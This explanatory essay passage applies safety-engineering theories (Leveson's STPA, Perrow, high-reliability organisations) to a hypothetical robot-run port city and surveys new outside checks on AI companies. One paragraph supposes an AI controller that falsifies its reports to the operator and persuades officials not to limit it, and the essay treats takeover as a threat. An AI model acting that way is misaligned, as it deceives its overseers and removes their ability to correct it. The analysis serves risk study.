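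### Does safety engineering stop at the machine?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its individual parts. Her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* describes accidents in which every part worked as specified. In 1999, for example, NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air.

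Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of a system, from the machine up to the legislature, limits the level below and needs accurate reports about what is happening there. In the port city, the levels might look like this:

| Who is in control | What they can do | What they need to know | How control could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety circuit | Stop one robot | Whether a person is near | It cannot recognise a blocked substation |
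| Port operator | Stop the fleet, refuse an update | Where the robots are and why | All the reports come from the controller |
| Robot maker | Correct or recall the software | What has gone wrong elsewhere | Customers do not report near misses |
| City government | Limit the fleet, pay for trained electricians | How far the city depends on robots | Nobody has the job of measuring this |

Her method, STPA, then examines how each command can cause harm when nobody gives it, someone gives it in the wrong situation, it comes too early or too late, or it ends too soon or lasts too long. When analyzing the command that stops the fleet, engineers would ask who might fail to send it, what happens to robots that are carrying patients, how long a decision takes, and who may restart the robots.

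On this view, safety engineering includes staffing, contracts and laws, so it could address almost every route described above, including the loss of the city's electricians. But the claim that good engineering can prevent a takeover is then much less useful to a robot maker, who controls only part of the system. The claim also becomes hard to refute, because people could blame any takeover on a badly designed government.

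Capable controllers pose another problem for the method. Leveson's higher levels depend on honest reports from the levels below, and a controller that falsified its reports could mislead the operator about conditions in the port. It might also persuade the officials who are supposed to limit it not to do so. Engineers can reduce the danger of false reports by giving the operator separate cameras, but they have no similar safeguard against persuasion.

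### Can complex systems avoid accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that nobody expected, and tight coupling lets trouble spread before people can work out what is wrong. A nuclear power station has both properties, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because cancelling one lecture does not cancel the next.

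Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. Perrow doubted that extra safeguards would solve such problems, since each one adds parts that can interact. He concluded that people should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

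Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor can halt a landing. Crews train constantly and report their own mistakes, and in an emergency the person who knows most takes charge, whatever their rank. Researchers call such groups high-reliability organisations.

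Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the safety record of American nuclear weapons, and in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* he found more support for Perrow. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. The alarm system was a safeguard, but it created a danger when faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm and pilots prepared to take off in fighters with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his lights.

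In 2009, Leveson and colleagues argued that Perrow was too pessimistic because engineers can choose simpler designs with looser coupling. They also objected that the Berkeley group had studied work that people could often delay or stop, such as landing an aircraft, and had sometimes confused reliability with safety.

For robots, the most useful part of this debate concerns coupling. A stopped fleet is an emergency if the port city has three hours of food, but if it has a month's supply, people have time to think. Slow updates and separate control systems also loosen the coupling. The habits of a carrier crew would help a robot operator too, especially the right of any worker to stop the machines. But crews learn by landing aircraft thousands of times, and nobody can practise stopping a takeover that way. Perrow and the Berkeley group studied equipment that fails by accident, so neither theory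 predicts how well an organisation would do against a controller that looks for weak points in its defences.

### Do the new checks on AI companies cover robots?

Several outside checks on AI developers began or took shape in late 2026. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI decides with them what they examine and can ask them to delay publication.

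These arrangements let outsiders see problems that a company might prefer to keep quiet. They still depend on the company's consent, and an assessor who finds a danger cannot order anyone to stop.

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised the White House that they will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The promises carry out a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

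On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek international agreement on a proposed "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

All of these checks were designed for AI companies and their models, though some could reach robots indirectly. Google and Nvidia supply models to robot makers, so an auditor could ask how those models behave when they control a machine. But the auditor would have no authority over the machine's brakes, its off switch or the number of robots connected to one server. AgiBot and Unitree, which make most of the world's humanoids, are not among the six companies.
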